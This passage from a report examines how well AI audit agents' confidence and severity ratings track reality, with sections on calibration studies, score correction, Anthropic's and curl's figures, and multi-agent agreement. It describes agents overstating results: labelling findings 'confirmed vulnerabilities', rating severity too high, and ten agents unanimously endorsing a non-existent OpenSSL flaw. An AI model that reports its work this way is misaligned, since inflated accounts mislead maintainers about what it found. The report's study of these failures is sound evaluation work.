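Looking for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models, cutting the ECE by 0.12 or 0.13. One patch that failed was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-searching reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the identifier and gave the patch 25%.

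It is less clear whether the instruction improved the reviewers' judgement. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for good and bad patches, which made it less overconfident but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad patches, but with only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

Even the bug-searching reviewers' improved estimates had worse Brier scores than a constant estimate would have had. The reviewers scored 0.51, 0.26 and 0.31, in the table's order. Using each model's actual success rate as the estimate for all its patches would have scored 0.17, 0.20 and 0.23.

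Seeing the patch may even have misled the reviewers. Agents that estimated the chance of success before anyone had attempted the task separated successes from failures slightly better than reviewers who saw the patch, with an AUROC of 0.64 for Claude and 0.62 for GPT. These differences could also be due to chance, but they fit the catalogue example, in which plausible code reassured the reviewer. Agents questioned partway through a task usually became less confident as they went on, but their confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

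An auditor who adapts the bug-search instruction has to tell the agent to look for reasons that a finding is false, such as a login check in another file. In the experiment, the reviewer looked for faults in the patch whose correctness it was estimating. In an audit, the agent is estimating whether a finding is true, so telling it to look for more bugs in the program could make it more confident in a false finding.

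#### GPT-5.1 on shopping, household and website tasks

Matsnev's June 2026 experiments tested whether GPT-5.1's stated confidence matched its success at online shopping, simulated household tasks and tasks on copies of real websites. The experiments used three ways of asking for confidence and five sets of tasks, two of which left out details the agent needed. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in all 15 combinations, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66.

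Its scores were much better for ranking. With the simplest prompt, its last stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 for shopping, despite an ECE of 0.48, and 0.85 for household tasks. On the website tasks, the AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than chance. So the same model and prompt can give a useful ranking on one kind of work and a useless one on another. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) similarly finds that, for code models, a measure can be useful for ranking but unsafe to treat as a probability, and that no single measure is reliable across tasks and models.

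Asking an agent for its confidence may also make it worse at the task. Five models completed an average of 28.6% of tasks with the simplest confidence prompt and 27.0% with the most elaborate one. Matsnev found that agents given the longer prompt sometimes focused on whether the request was clear enough and neglected the task. The difference is small, but an audit team can avoid the problem by asking for confidence in a separate request after the agent has finished.

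#### Confidence about security

The study by Siddiq and colleagues is the closest to an audit, because its models judged whether code was secure. They collected 36,000 programs written for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. Depending on the model, 5% to 17% of the programs both worked and resisted the test attacks. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was about 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

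Having the model list possible weaknesses before stating its confidence had mixed effects. At the least random output setting, it made calibration worse for all three models. At the most random setting, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's ECE to about 0.07, but the Brier score was 0.12, slightly worse than the score of about 0.11 from predicting the 12% success rate for every program.

Calibration was much worse when the models had to repair real vulnerabilities in whole projects. All three had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.7. Between 45% and 82% of the increase came from patches that wouldn't build, which the researchers counted as insecure, so the comparison exaggerates how badly the models judged security. Among patches that did build, the ECE was about 0.5.

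GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already old, small models when the researchers tested them in February 2026, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current audit agents. The models were also judging code they had just written, whereas an auditor usually judges someone else's.

### Correcting the scores

Once maintainers have judged some findings, anyone can use the verdicts to correct the agent's later scores. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve:

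corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* × *s* + *b*))

Here *s* is the agent's original score, often expressed as the logarithm of its odds. The fitting procedure chooses *a* and *b* so that the curve matches the verdicts as closely as possible. For the ten findings about the booking program, *a* is about 2.05 and *b* is about −3.13, which turns a score of 90% into 80% and 70% into 20%. The curve also covers scores the agent hasn't used before, so a new score of 80% would become about 43%.

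Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose maintainers judge 20 findings at each of three scores and find that 4 are true at 70%, 12 at 80% and 10 at 90%. The shares are 20%, 60% and 50%. Because the share falls between the top two scores, the method merges those groups. A score of 70% becomes 20%, and scores of 80% and 90% both become 55%. Isotonic regression can follow any rising pattern, so it needs more verdicts than Platt scaling, which has only two numbers to estimate.

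Neither method can move a true finding above a false one that the agent scored higher, unless Platt scaling produces a negative *a*, which would mean the agent's ranking was backwards. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that came from looking for bugs, but the AUROC was still 0.58. A maintainer would get well-calibrated probabilities that were of little help in deciding which patch to check first.

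A correction can also fail when the work changes. When Zhang and colleagues trained their whole-run method on multiple-choice questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE was 0.50. When they trained it on that exam, the ECE was 0.03. Transfer between two similar sets of factual questions worked as well as training directly on the target set. An audit team should therefore expect to need new verdicts when it moves from web applications to operating-system code, or when the developer replaces the model.

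The odds rule from the first section can correct for the base rate, which is part of the problem. In the booking program, four of the five true findings got 90%, as did one of the five false ones, so a score of 90% has a likelihood ratio of 4. Half the findings there were true, so the score raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. On a project where only 10% of the agent's findings are true, the same score gives odds of 4:9, or 31%. This assumes that the agent scores true and false findings as it did in the booking program, which an auditor could check with a few dozen verdicts from the new project.

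Dey and colleagues propose a way to adapt a correction when the new project has no verdicts. They train a probe on old, labelled cases, run it on the new ones, and fit the isotonic curve to the probe's predictions as if they were outcomes. The probe can be wrong about individual cases without distorting the curve, as long as its errors cancel out at each score. If the probe is consistently too optimistic about the new project, the corrected scores will be too. The researchers therefore recommend testing any correction on fresh, labelled cases before adopting it.

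### What supports the numbers that tools print

Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, present a scanner that looks for security flaws in software built around AI agents. It works by fixed rules, without a model, and gives each finding a confidence value that its developers chose. A dangerous operation starts at 0.90 if it is in a function that an AI agent can call and 0.55 if it is in an ordinary function. If the code cleans the input first, the scanner multiplies the value by 0.20. The final value determines the label:

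| Confidence | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.92 or more | Block |
| 0.60 to 0.92 | Warn |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | Info |
| Below 0.30 | Suppressed |

A dangerous operation with cleaned input in an agent's function would thus fall to 0.18, and the developer wouldn't see it.

On a test set with 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms, so 87% of its reports were true. That is good evidence for the tool as a whole. But its developers don't report how many findings were true under each label, and they acknowledge that they set the thresholds by experience, without a formal model. These results don't show whether findings at 0.92 are true 92% of the time. The test set is also too small to measure this precisely. If 19 of 20 "block" findings were true, the real rate could still be from about 75% to nearly 100%.

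The values also reflect severity, not only the chance that a finding is true. The developers start agent functions at a higher confidence because of the "elevated risk" there. Users can reasonably use the labels to decide which findings to read first, but not as probabilities.

RuleForge has better support for its scores, though it does a different job from an audit agent. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon Web Services uses the system to write rules that recognise web requests exploiting published vulnerabilities. A bad rule could miss attacks or mark ordinary visitors as attackers, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimates the probability that the rule misses some malicious requests and the probability that it targets something merely associated with the vulnerability. RuleForge subtracts each estimate from one and multiplies the results. If the estimates are 20% and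 10%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

The team compared the scores for 100 rules with how the rules performed on real web traffic. A rule passed if more than 70% of the internet addresses it flagged were already labelled malicious. The AUROC was 0.75, so a rule that passed outscored one that failed about three times in four. The ECE was 0.17, which means the scores differed from the actual pass rates by about 17 percentage points on average. The traffic test is an imperfect measure of a rule's quality, since an address can be malicious for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability.

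Before settling on these questions, the team asked the model to state its confidence while writing the rule. The answers always fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and didn't help tell good rules from bad. General questions about confidence also did poorly, and asking about problems with a rule worked better than asking whether it was correct. This matches the result from Kaddour and colleagues on a more relevant kind of material. The specific questions came from discussions of what human reviewers look for, so audit teams should probably write their own for each class of flaw. For a missing access check, they could ask how likely it is that another component blocks the request.

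The scores were also useful in practice. In a trial on 50 vulnerabilities, RuleForge sent low-scoring rules back to be rewritten, along with the model's reasons. It produced as many good rules as before and 67% fewer false positives. The trial didn't separate the effect of the scores from that of the written reasons, and the reasons may account for much of the improvement.

### From coding tasks to audits

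Auditors shouldn't expect the same amount of overconfidence as in these experiments, because it depends on how often the agents succeed. Gemini's average estimate of 77% was 55 points too high when 22% of its patches worked. About 90% of the best audit systems' filtered findings are true, so an average estimate of 77% for those findings would be 13 points too low. Subtracting a standard amount from every agent's confidence would make them seem even less likely to be true.

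Weak separation is more likely to carry over, at least for agents that review finished work. A well-written false finding is as convincing as a plausible patch, and an audit agent often lacks the fact that would show whether a finding is true, as with the clinic's gateway. But a finding is a single claim about existing code, which should be easier to judge than a patch that has to pass every test. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better. RuleForge's 0.75 is the most relevant figure, but it is for detection rules.

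None of these experiments compared an audit agent's confidence with maintainers' verdicts on its findings. A team with a backlog could do this with fairly little work. It could pick 300 unreviewed findings at random and have the agent, in a fresh session, look for reasons that each one is false before giving a probability that it is real. Once people have judged all 300, the team could fit a correction to the scores on 200 of them and test it on the other 100. If the AUROC on those 100 is close to 0.5, the team should ignore the scores and use the base rate for each class of flaw. If it is closer to 0.8, the corrected scores could help sort the thousands of findings that nobody has read.

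The team would first have to decide what the probability refers to. In the coding experiments, success meant passing the tests. An audit agent could rightly be 95% sure that a function mishandles long input, while the chance that maintainers accept this as a vulnerability is 15%. If the team scored the agent on acceptance, reports like those that curl's maintainers classed as "just a bug" would make it look badly overconfident even if it was well calibrated about the code.

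## What exactly a finding claims: a fault, a vulnerability or a severity

In November 2026, Anthropic and the curl project published figures on how often Claude's findings are genuine. Anthropic's figure was 94% and curl's was 11%. They differ mostly because Anthropic counted all findings that described a real problem, while curl counted only those that described a vulnerability.

### Anthropic's 94% and curl's 11%

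Anthropic (2026) lists, on its disclosure dashboard for 2 November, 37,966 candidates that its models found in open-source software over the past year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real. In each review, a firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real bug and, if so, rates its severity.

The 6,009 include problems that somebody had already reported and problems that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic counts these because the firms give their verdicts before maintainers have seen the reports and made their own decisions. It warns that the total is only a proxy for impact. The number of patches is a more reliable proxy, although patches take time. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings Anthropic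 had reported to them.

On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects that sign up. Stenberg later published the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

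The last finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem. That is close to Anthropic's 94.2%, and in a batch of 45 the difference could easily be chance. The two records therefore show similar rates of real faults but different rates of vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but described problems as vulnerabilities far too readily.

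How OSS Scanner compares with other reporters also depends on what counts as success. Of the reports curl received earlier in 2026, roughly 15% described vulnerabilities and 43% described "just a bug", so fewer than 60% identified a real problem of either kind. OSS Scanner did far better, at 91%. If only vulnerabilities count, it did slightly worse, at 11% compared with roughly 15%, but 45 findings are too few to distinguish those rates.

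### What "confirmed" meant in the Mythos scan

curl had already been through a smaller version of this dispute. Stenberg describes it in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Somebody with access to Claude Mythos Preview ran it on curl's source code, and on 6 May the project received a report with five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl security team had reduced the five to one, with low severity. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was just a bug.

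According to the note that Stenberg reproduces, the scan's subagents read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate against the source code before recording it. "Confirmed" therefore meant that the AI had looked at the code again. This is a reasonable way to catch a misread line. But the three findings about documented behaviour failed because curl had never promised to behave differently, which rereading the source couldn't reveal.

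The same report listed about twenty bugs that Mythos did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. So Mythos identified faults very accurately but was much less accurate in judging which of them mattered for security. Stenberg adds that human reporters also struggle with this distinction.

### From a fault to a vulnerability

To show that a fault is a vulnerability, an auditor must also establish that an attacker can trigger it in the program as people use it, and that the project's threat model covers the harm.

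A fault can fail the first condition by luck. In September 2025, a researcher correctly reported a security flaw in curl's support for krb5-ftp, a way of logging in to file servers. The feature turned out to be broken for other reasons, so nobody could reach the flaw. The maintainers didn't record it as a vulnerability, and they removed the feature.

The second condition depends on what each project promises. *not a security issue* (2026) describes an AI-assisted scan of curl that found a function with no limit on how deeply it could call itself. The scanner built a 150,000-line configuration file, ran curl with it and recorded the crash. It filed the problem as an ordinary bug because curl doesn't defend users against command lines or configuration files that an attacker has persuaded them to use.

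The scanner took that rule from curl's disclosure policy, which explains that anyone who can trick a user into running a crafted curl command could have them run a far more destructive command instead. The policy also excludes small memory leaks and most crashes caused by a malicious server. Its explanations help an agent apply the rules to cases it doesn't list.

Reading the policy helped in that scan, but it won't settle every case. Agents often report that a function doesn't do what its documentation describes. This is usually an ordinary bug, as when a function stops the program after an error instead of returning an empty result as documented. But if the function is supposed to remove dangerous code from a web page and leaves it in, that is a vulnerability. To tell these apart, the agent has to recognise which documented behaviour other people rely on for their security.

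#### Multiplying the chances

Suppose an agent audits a company's invoicing program and reports that a very long customer name makes the program write outside its allocated memory. The agent has read the function but has not run it. The form for entering names may shorten them before they are long enough to cause harm. Only the company's clerks can use the form, and the project may treat clerks as trusted.

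The agent could estimate how likely each claim is, assuming that the claims before it are true:

| Claim | Chance if the earlier claims are true | Chance that all claims so far are true | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function writes outside its memory | 90% | 90% | Anyone who can run the function |
| A name that long can get past the form | 40% | 36% | Anyone who can run the whole program |
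| The threat model covers attacks by clerks | 50% | 18% | The maintainers |
| The severity is high or critical | 30% | 5% | The maintainers, or a reviewer who knows their rules |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the third column. The chance of a vulnerability is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%, and the chance of a severe vulnerability is 0.18 × 0.3, or about 5%.

If the agent reported 100 findings like this one, about 90 would be right about the code, 18 would be vulnerabilities and 5 would be severe. The agent's developer could truthfully advertise a precision of 90%, even though a maintainer who read each finding as a claim of a vulnerability would be right to say that 82% were wrong.

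Multiplying the estimates works only if each one assumes that the earlier claims are true. If the agent lowered its threat model estimate to 50% partly because it doubted that a long name could get past the form, multiplying by 40% would count that doubt twice.

Separate estimates also help a maintainer decide what to check. A reproducer that calls the function directly is often the easiest kind to write, but it would test only the fault, the claim least in doubt. If the function failed on a long name, the chance of a vulnerability would rise only from 18% to 20%. If the maintainer typed a long name into the form and the form accepted it, the chance would rise to 45%. If the form cut the name off, the fault could not be exploited this way. The maintainer may also know without testing whether the project trusts its clerks.

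curl's verdicts follow the same pattern. The 45 findings were right about the code 91% of the time, but only 5 of the 41 real problems (12%) were vulnerabilities.

### Which findings get a verdict

Anthropic's 94.2% applies to the findings that the firms reviewed, which are 17% of all candidates and not a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes problems it thinks are severe. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from May, reports that Claude had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidates (27%) as high or critical. Anthropic's dashboard from the same day lists 1,900 reviewed findings, and by the update's figures about 1,752 of them (92%) had one of those ratings.

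That leaves about 148 reviewed findings with lower ratings, and about 139 of them (94%) were real. This gives no sign that the less severe candidates are more often false. But 148 is a small number, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose them.

Without some assumption about the unreviewed candidates, the November figures show only that between 16% and 99% of the 37,966 candidates are real. Those limits correspond to every unreviewed candidate being false or every one being true, and neither is plausible. The firms could estimate the overall share to within about five percentage points by reviewing 400 candidates picked at random.

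An estimate for all candidates would still not describe the findings that maintainers receive. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before triage. By November, maintainers had received 5,087 findings, 3,225 of them without outside review. Anthropic notes that these 3,225 may include false positives, but it calls all 5,087 "vulnerabilities" in its headline.

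The curl batch has different biases. The maintainers judged all 45 findings, with no earlier selection of the most promising ones. But the batch did not include OSS Scanner's most important discovery in curl, the use-after-free that Tong reported in September. The maintainers rated its severity high, a rating they have given very few flaws since 2021. Including it would raise the share of vulnerabilities only from 11% to 13%, but finding it probably helped curl's users more than finding the other five vulnerabilities combined.

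curl is also an unusually hard target. Before the Mythos scan in May, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year. An agent that scans code after so much work will find fewer serious flaws than it would in a neglected project, even if it is just as accurate about each fault.

According to Stenberg, curl's maintainers have also gradually raised their requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, and they now class more unlikely or far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Many recent reports depend on strange sequences of options that no real application would use, and Stenberg sees little benefit to users in publishing security warnings about them. The volume of reports also contributed to the change, because each accepted vulnerability requires an advisory and a public record as well as a fix. Some of the 36 "just bugs" might therefore have been classed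 as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier.

If an agent's findings led to ten accepted vulnerabilities last year and five this year, the agent may have become worse, or the maintainers may have become stricter about what they accept as vulnerabilities. A track record that counts faults and vulnerabilities separately, and notes which version of the project's policy applied, would show which explanation is more likely.

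### How much severity ratings differ

A severity rating claims more than that a problem is real. Of the 1,752 findings in the May update that Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity. So nearly a third of the real problems were less serious than Claude had estimated. The 90.6% shows how often these findings were real, but a maintainer deciding whether to interrupt other work for a "high" finding needs the 62.4%.

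Anthropic's November dashboard appears to show much closer agreement. It compares the ratings for 1,868 findings that both Claude and an outside firm had assessed:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The firms' ratings matched Claude's exactly in 88% of cases. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 1,373 (96%) high or critical. The comparable figure for the real problems in May was 69%.

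Claude may have become better at rating severity, but how findings were selected could explain much of the change. The table includes only findings on Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports severe problems first, so a finding that Claude rates high and a firm rates low is less likely to reach the ledger and appear in the table. Even among the findings on the ledger, the firms lowered 132 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

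#### VulnCheck's comparison with maintainers

Maintainers seem to disagree with Claude more than the firms do. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the findings on the ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of free sources.

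Garrity doesn't give the number of findings behind these percentages. With 100 findings, random variation could move the maintainers' figure by about ten points either way, which would still leave a wide gap. Selection bias is a bigger problem. Anthropic records a maintainer's severity rating only when the maintainer provides one, usually in a published advisory. Maintainers who decide a report isn't a vulnerability don't normally publish an advisory, so the comparison probably leaves out the strongest disagreements.

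The public record supports Garrity's figures only loosely. Anthropic's November dashboard lists 95 public vulnerability records with severities, and 52 of them (55%) are high or critical. That share is much closer to the maintainers' 51.3% than to Claude's 91.5%, but the list doesn't show who assigned each severity, and it includes records added after Garrity's analysis.

Some of Garrity's other criticisms are less convincing. Garrity doubted Anthropic's rate of true positives because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when the problem was already known, or when an edit to its details created a new entry, so a withdrawn finding wasn't necessarily false. Garrity's point about missing data is stronger. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings at the time and the ledger only 202, so any percentage calculated from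 the ledger was based on incomplete data.

Anthropic explains the disagreement by saying that maintainers often have their own severity rules, which Claude can't see when it rates a finding, and that one maintainer may rate as low what another would rate as critical. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity. One exception is a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, for which Anthropic shortens the deadline regardless of the maintainer's rating.

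### Official ratings also disagree

Maintainers know how people use their software, so deferring to their severity ratings is sensible, but those ratings are not a fixed standard of truth. Many organisations rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor makes eight judgements about a vulnerability, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data they could read, and a formula turns these into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and higher scores are critical.

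*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares how 44,180 vulnerabilities were rated by the US National Vulnerability Database and by the software vendors and other organisations that publish vulnerability records. For 194 of the 266 organisations (73%), the organisation and the database differed on at least one of the eight judgements in the typical case. Some organisations were also inconsistent in their own ratings. Microsoft, for example, gave vulnerabilities with identical descriptions ratings from medium to critical.

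Some of this disagreement is human error, but some is legitimate, because a flaw can be more dangerous in one product than in another. Scoring an agent's severity ratings against one organisation's verdicts therefore partly measures how well the agent predicts that organisation's habits. Zhang and colleagues saw this in prediction models, whose accuracy could fall by 40% when the researchers trained them on one source of ratings and tested them on another.

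curl avoids CVSS altogether and uses four words instead: low, medium, high and critical. Its treatment of OSS Scanner's findings shows that the boundary between severity and validity is not always clear. The scanner rated one of the 45 findings medium and 44 low. The maintainers lowered the medium one to low, agreed with four of the low ratings and moved the other 40 below low. At curl, a problem below low is by definition not a vulnerability. Much of the dispute about whether these findings were "real vulnerabilities" was thus a disagreement about one step on a severity scale.

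### Why models rate problems too high

In the available experiments, agents mostly rate problems too high. If disagreement about severity were only a matter of taste, they would rate them too low about as often. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 bug bounty reports whose CVSS ratings the vendor and the researcher had agreed on. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports, compared with 39.2% for answering "medium" every time.

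Every combination rated at least 45% of the reports too high, and the worst overrated 91%. When the prompt included an example report with its rating, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in four models that assessed 384 known vulnerabilities. Most of the models in both studies are old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, so the size of the error is a poor guide to current agents. The tendency to rate too high, however, matches what curl and VulnCheck observed in 2026.

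Feng and colleagues trace the inflated ratings to three confusions. Each could occur in an audit of the clinic's booking program:

- **Treating possible harm as demonstrated harm.** A report shows that a visitor can see one patient's name and adds that this "could lead to" the theft of every record. The model rates the theft.
- **Treating extensive damage as a broken boundary.** CVSS raises the score if an attack on one component affects resources under a different security authority. A model may apply this increase because the damage is large, even though it all stays within the booking program.
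- **Treating missing information as the worst case.** The report doesn't mention whether the clinic's gateway blocks outsiders, and the model assumes that it lets them in.

Feng and colleagues also give a deeper reason why ratings tend to be too high. One plausible attack is enough to support a high rating, but a low rating implies that no worse attack exists, and a report rarely contains evidence for that. So some overrating would occur even if a model understood the rules perfectly. Overrating is not always a mistake, since a cautious reader may want to know about a serious possibility that nobody has ruled out. But the report should then present it as a possibility rather than include it in the severity rating.

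Bug bounty reports make the problem worse because bounties reward writers for stressing what could go wrong. Similarly, an agent that rates its own report can be misled by its dramatic description.

One remedy is to record the facts behind a rating. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complains that the ledger gives severity ratings from Claude, the firms and the maintainers without the judgements that led to them. A reader can see that Claude chose "high" and a maintainer "low", but not whether they disagreed about the damage or about how hard the attack would be.

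Feng and colleagues tried a report format that separates what the reporter claims from what they observed. One original report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. A frontier model concluded that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and gave the problem a severity score of 6.1. With the new format, the same model gave it 4.2. Both scores count as medium severity. The researchers tried the format on only four reports, and three of those had conflicting published ratings, so it is hard to be sure which scores were right.

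The format at least makes the open questions visible, as the rewritten report on the clinic's patient records did for the gateway.

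## Whether agreement between agents counts as confirmation

An auditor who doubts an agent's finding can cheaply ask another agent about it. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that having agents check security alerts cost an average of $0.003 to $0.19 per alert. Many pipelines therefore raise a finding's grade when further agents endorse it, or when they try to disprove it and fail. The Admiralty Code reserves "confirmed" for claims that a different source supports, and a second agent may not differ enough from the first to count as a different source.

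### How much a second check adds

Five of the 45 findings that curl received from OSS Scanner in November were vulnerabilities. Before any further evidence, a similar finding would therefore have about an 11% chance of being a vulnerability.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent tries to refute each finding and fails for 90% of the real vulnerabilities and 20% of the false findings. Surviving this check has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so it raises the odds that a finding is real from 5:40 to 22.5:40, a probability of 36%.

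A second agent with the same error rates then checks the findings that the first one cleared. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the first agent's, its clearance also has a ratio of 4.5, and the probability rises to 72%. But suppose it tends to misread the same code in the same way. It still clears 90% of the vulnerabilities, but it also clears 60% of the false findings that fooled the first agent. Its clearance then has a ratio of only 1.5, and the probability rises to 46%. With 900 findings, the numbers would be:

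| Findings remaining | Vulnerabilities | Others | Share that are vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 800 | 11% |
| After the first check | 90 | 160 | 36% |
| After an independent second check | 81 | 32 | 72% |
| After a second check that mostly repeats the first | 81 | 96 | 46% |

A maintainer who reads "two agents endorsed this" can't tell which of the last two rows applies, and the gap between those rows widens with more agents. Ten independent clearances would raise the odds to more than 400,000 to 1, while ten exact repeats would leave the probability at 36%.

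### The case for counting agreement

If agents mostly make different mistakes, several of them will rarely make the same one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes the majority answer from a panel of independently trained models and reports that this can outperform models trained to grade reasoning. It treats the independence of the models' errors as the deciding factor.

Some security data supports treating agreement between agents as confirmation. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models looked for signs of attack in computer logs. Of their false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models each, and 19 came from four or more. Requiring four models to agree would have removed nearly all the false alarms. The models were from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 generation, so newer ones may share more false alarms.

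In 18 of the 19 shared false alarms, the models relied heavily on suspicious-looking names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Any number of reviewers can agree on a false alarm because the same name misled them all.

Requiring agreement also discards true findings. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) required six of ten models to agree, which reduced false alarms but lost real flaws that only a few models had found. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and harness on a production codebase. Of the 265 security flaws they confirmed, 38 were found by only one model. The lack of a report from any other agent is therefore weak evidence against a finding.

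### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, including the encryption library OpenSSL. The first OpenSSL campaign used more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to object to the others' findings. The agents reported a flaw in the code for CMS, a format for encrypted messages.

A CMS message can carry its own key, which the sender pads to a standard length and encrypts for the recipient. In a Bleichenbacher attack, an attacker sends many altered versions of the encrypted key and watches how the recipient's software responds. If the responses reveal which versions have valid padding, the attacker can gradually work out the key. The agents believed OpenSSL's responses revealed this.

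Ten agents assigned to the question, including a more capable model as arbiter, unanimously confirmed the flaw and rated its severity 5.9 out of 10. (Agarwal writes elsewhere that all 80 or more agents endorsed it, but the detailed account describes a unanimous verdict only from these ten.) A separate agent that had not seen the discussion then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. In the two with a wrong key, OpenSSL returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing and the flaw did not exist.

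The reviewers had all assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. This is true only of the original message. If an altered version happens to have valid padding, OpenSSL gets a wrong key from it, and the message fails a later integrity check. The result looks the same to an attacker as invalid padding.

One case can't show how often unanimous agents are wrong. But if these ten reviews had been independent and as good as the checks in the example, all ten would have cleared a false finding only about once in ten million attempts. A shared mistake is a much more plausible explanation.

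### Refuting findings in stages

After this failure, Agarwal made a practical test mandatory. In the method's final form, several hunters search different parts of the code with different background material, such as past flaws or a list of recently changed files. Each hunter must also explain why its candidate might not be exploitable. The candidates then go through four stages:

1. In stage A, one agent argues that the candidate is a vulnerability and two try to refute it. The refuters see only the claim, so the advocate's reasoning can't mislead them. The candidate survives if the advocate describes a plausible attack and neither refuter finds a reason in the code to reject it.
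2. In stage B, two advocates face three refuters with different amounts of context. One refuter sees all the earlier analysis and another sees only the claim. The third, from a more capable tier of models, gets a selective summary.
3. In stage C, agents test the candidate on the actual software and challenge its severity rating. They lowered the rating in eight of nine measured cases.
4. In stage D, an agent from another company's model family receives a short summary and writes its own critique.

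A candidate with a strong argument but no successful test can go on to stage D with a warning attached. A person reviews the remaining candidates before reporting them.

The process rejected about 135 of 171 candidates (79%). In the two projects where Agarwal used the settled version from the start, it rejected 25 of 30. The wider campaign led to four vulnerability records (three public and one under embargo) and eight security-related fixes without a record.

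These rejection rates don't measure accuracy, because nobody checked how many of the rejected candidates were real. Agents unanimously rejected at least one real flaw, an overflow in the colour-management library lcms2, because an attack seemed to need a file of at least 174 MB. Agarwal overrode them, and an agent with a different assignment found a 4.8 KB file that worked.

There is some evidence that the separate parts of the method help. Three agents that read the same specification for the encryption library wolfSSL all got the order of some bytes wrong, and a reviewer that started without their analysis caught the mistake. In libfuse, a library for building file systems, a model from another family found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved.

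Across all the projects, the critic from another model family rejected about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages. But the reported rates for stages A and B account for about 134 of the 135 rejections, which leaves about one. Agarwal assigned rejections to stages after the fact, so the breakdown is approximate. One person ran the whole project, changed the method along the way and never removed a stage to measure its effect.

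How much unanimity should raise confidence depends on how often agents agree on true findings compared with false ones. Agarwal documents several unanimous mistakes but doesn't count how often unanimous agents were right, so the conclusion that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself goes too far. Sometimes the agents are right and the official answer is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 test questions, and when nearly all of them chose the same "wrong" answer, the test was sometimes at fault.

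### How often models make the same mistake

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested engineers' hope that software could be made reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. Their 27 programmers worked separately, but the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

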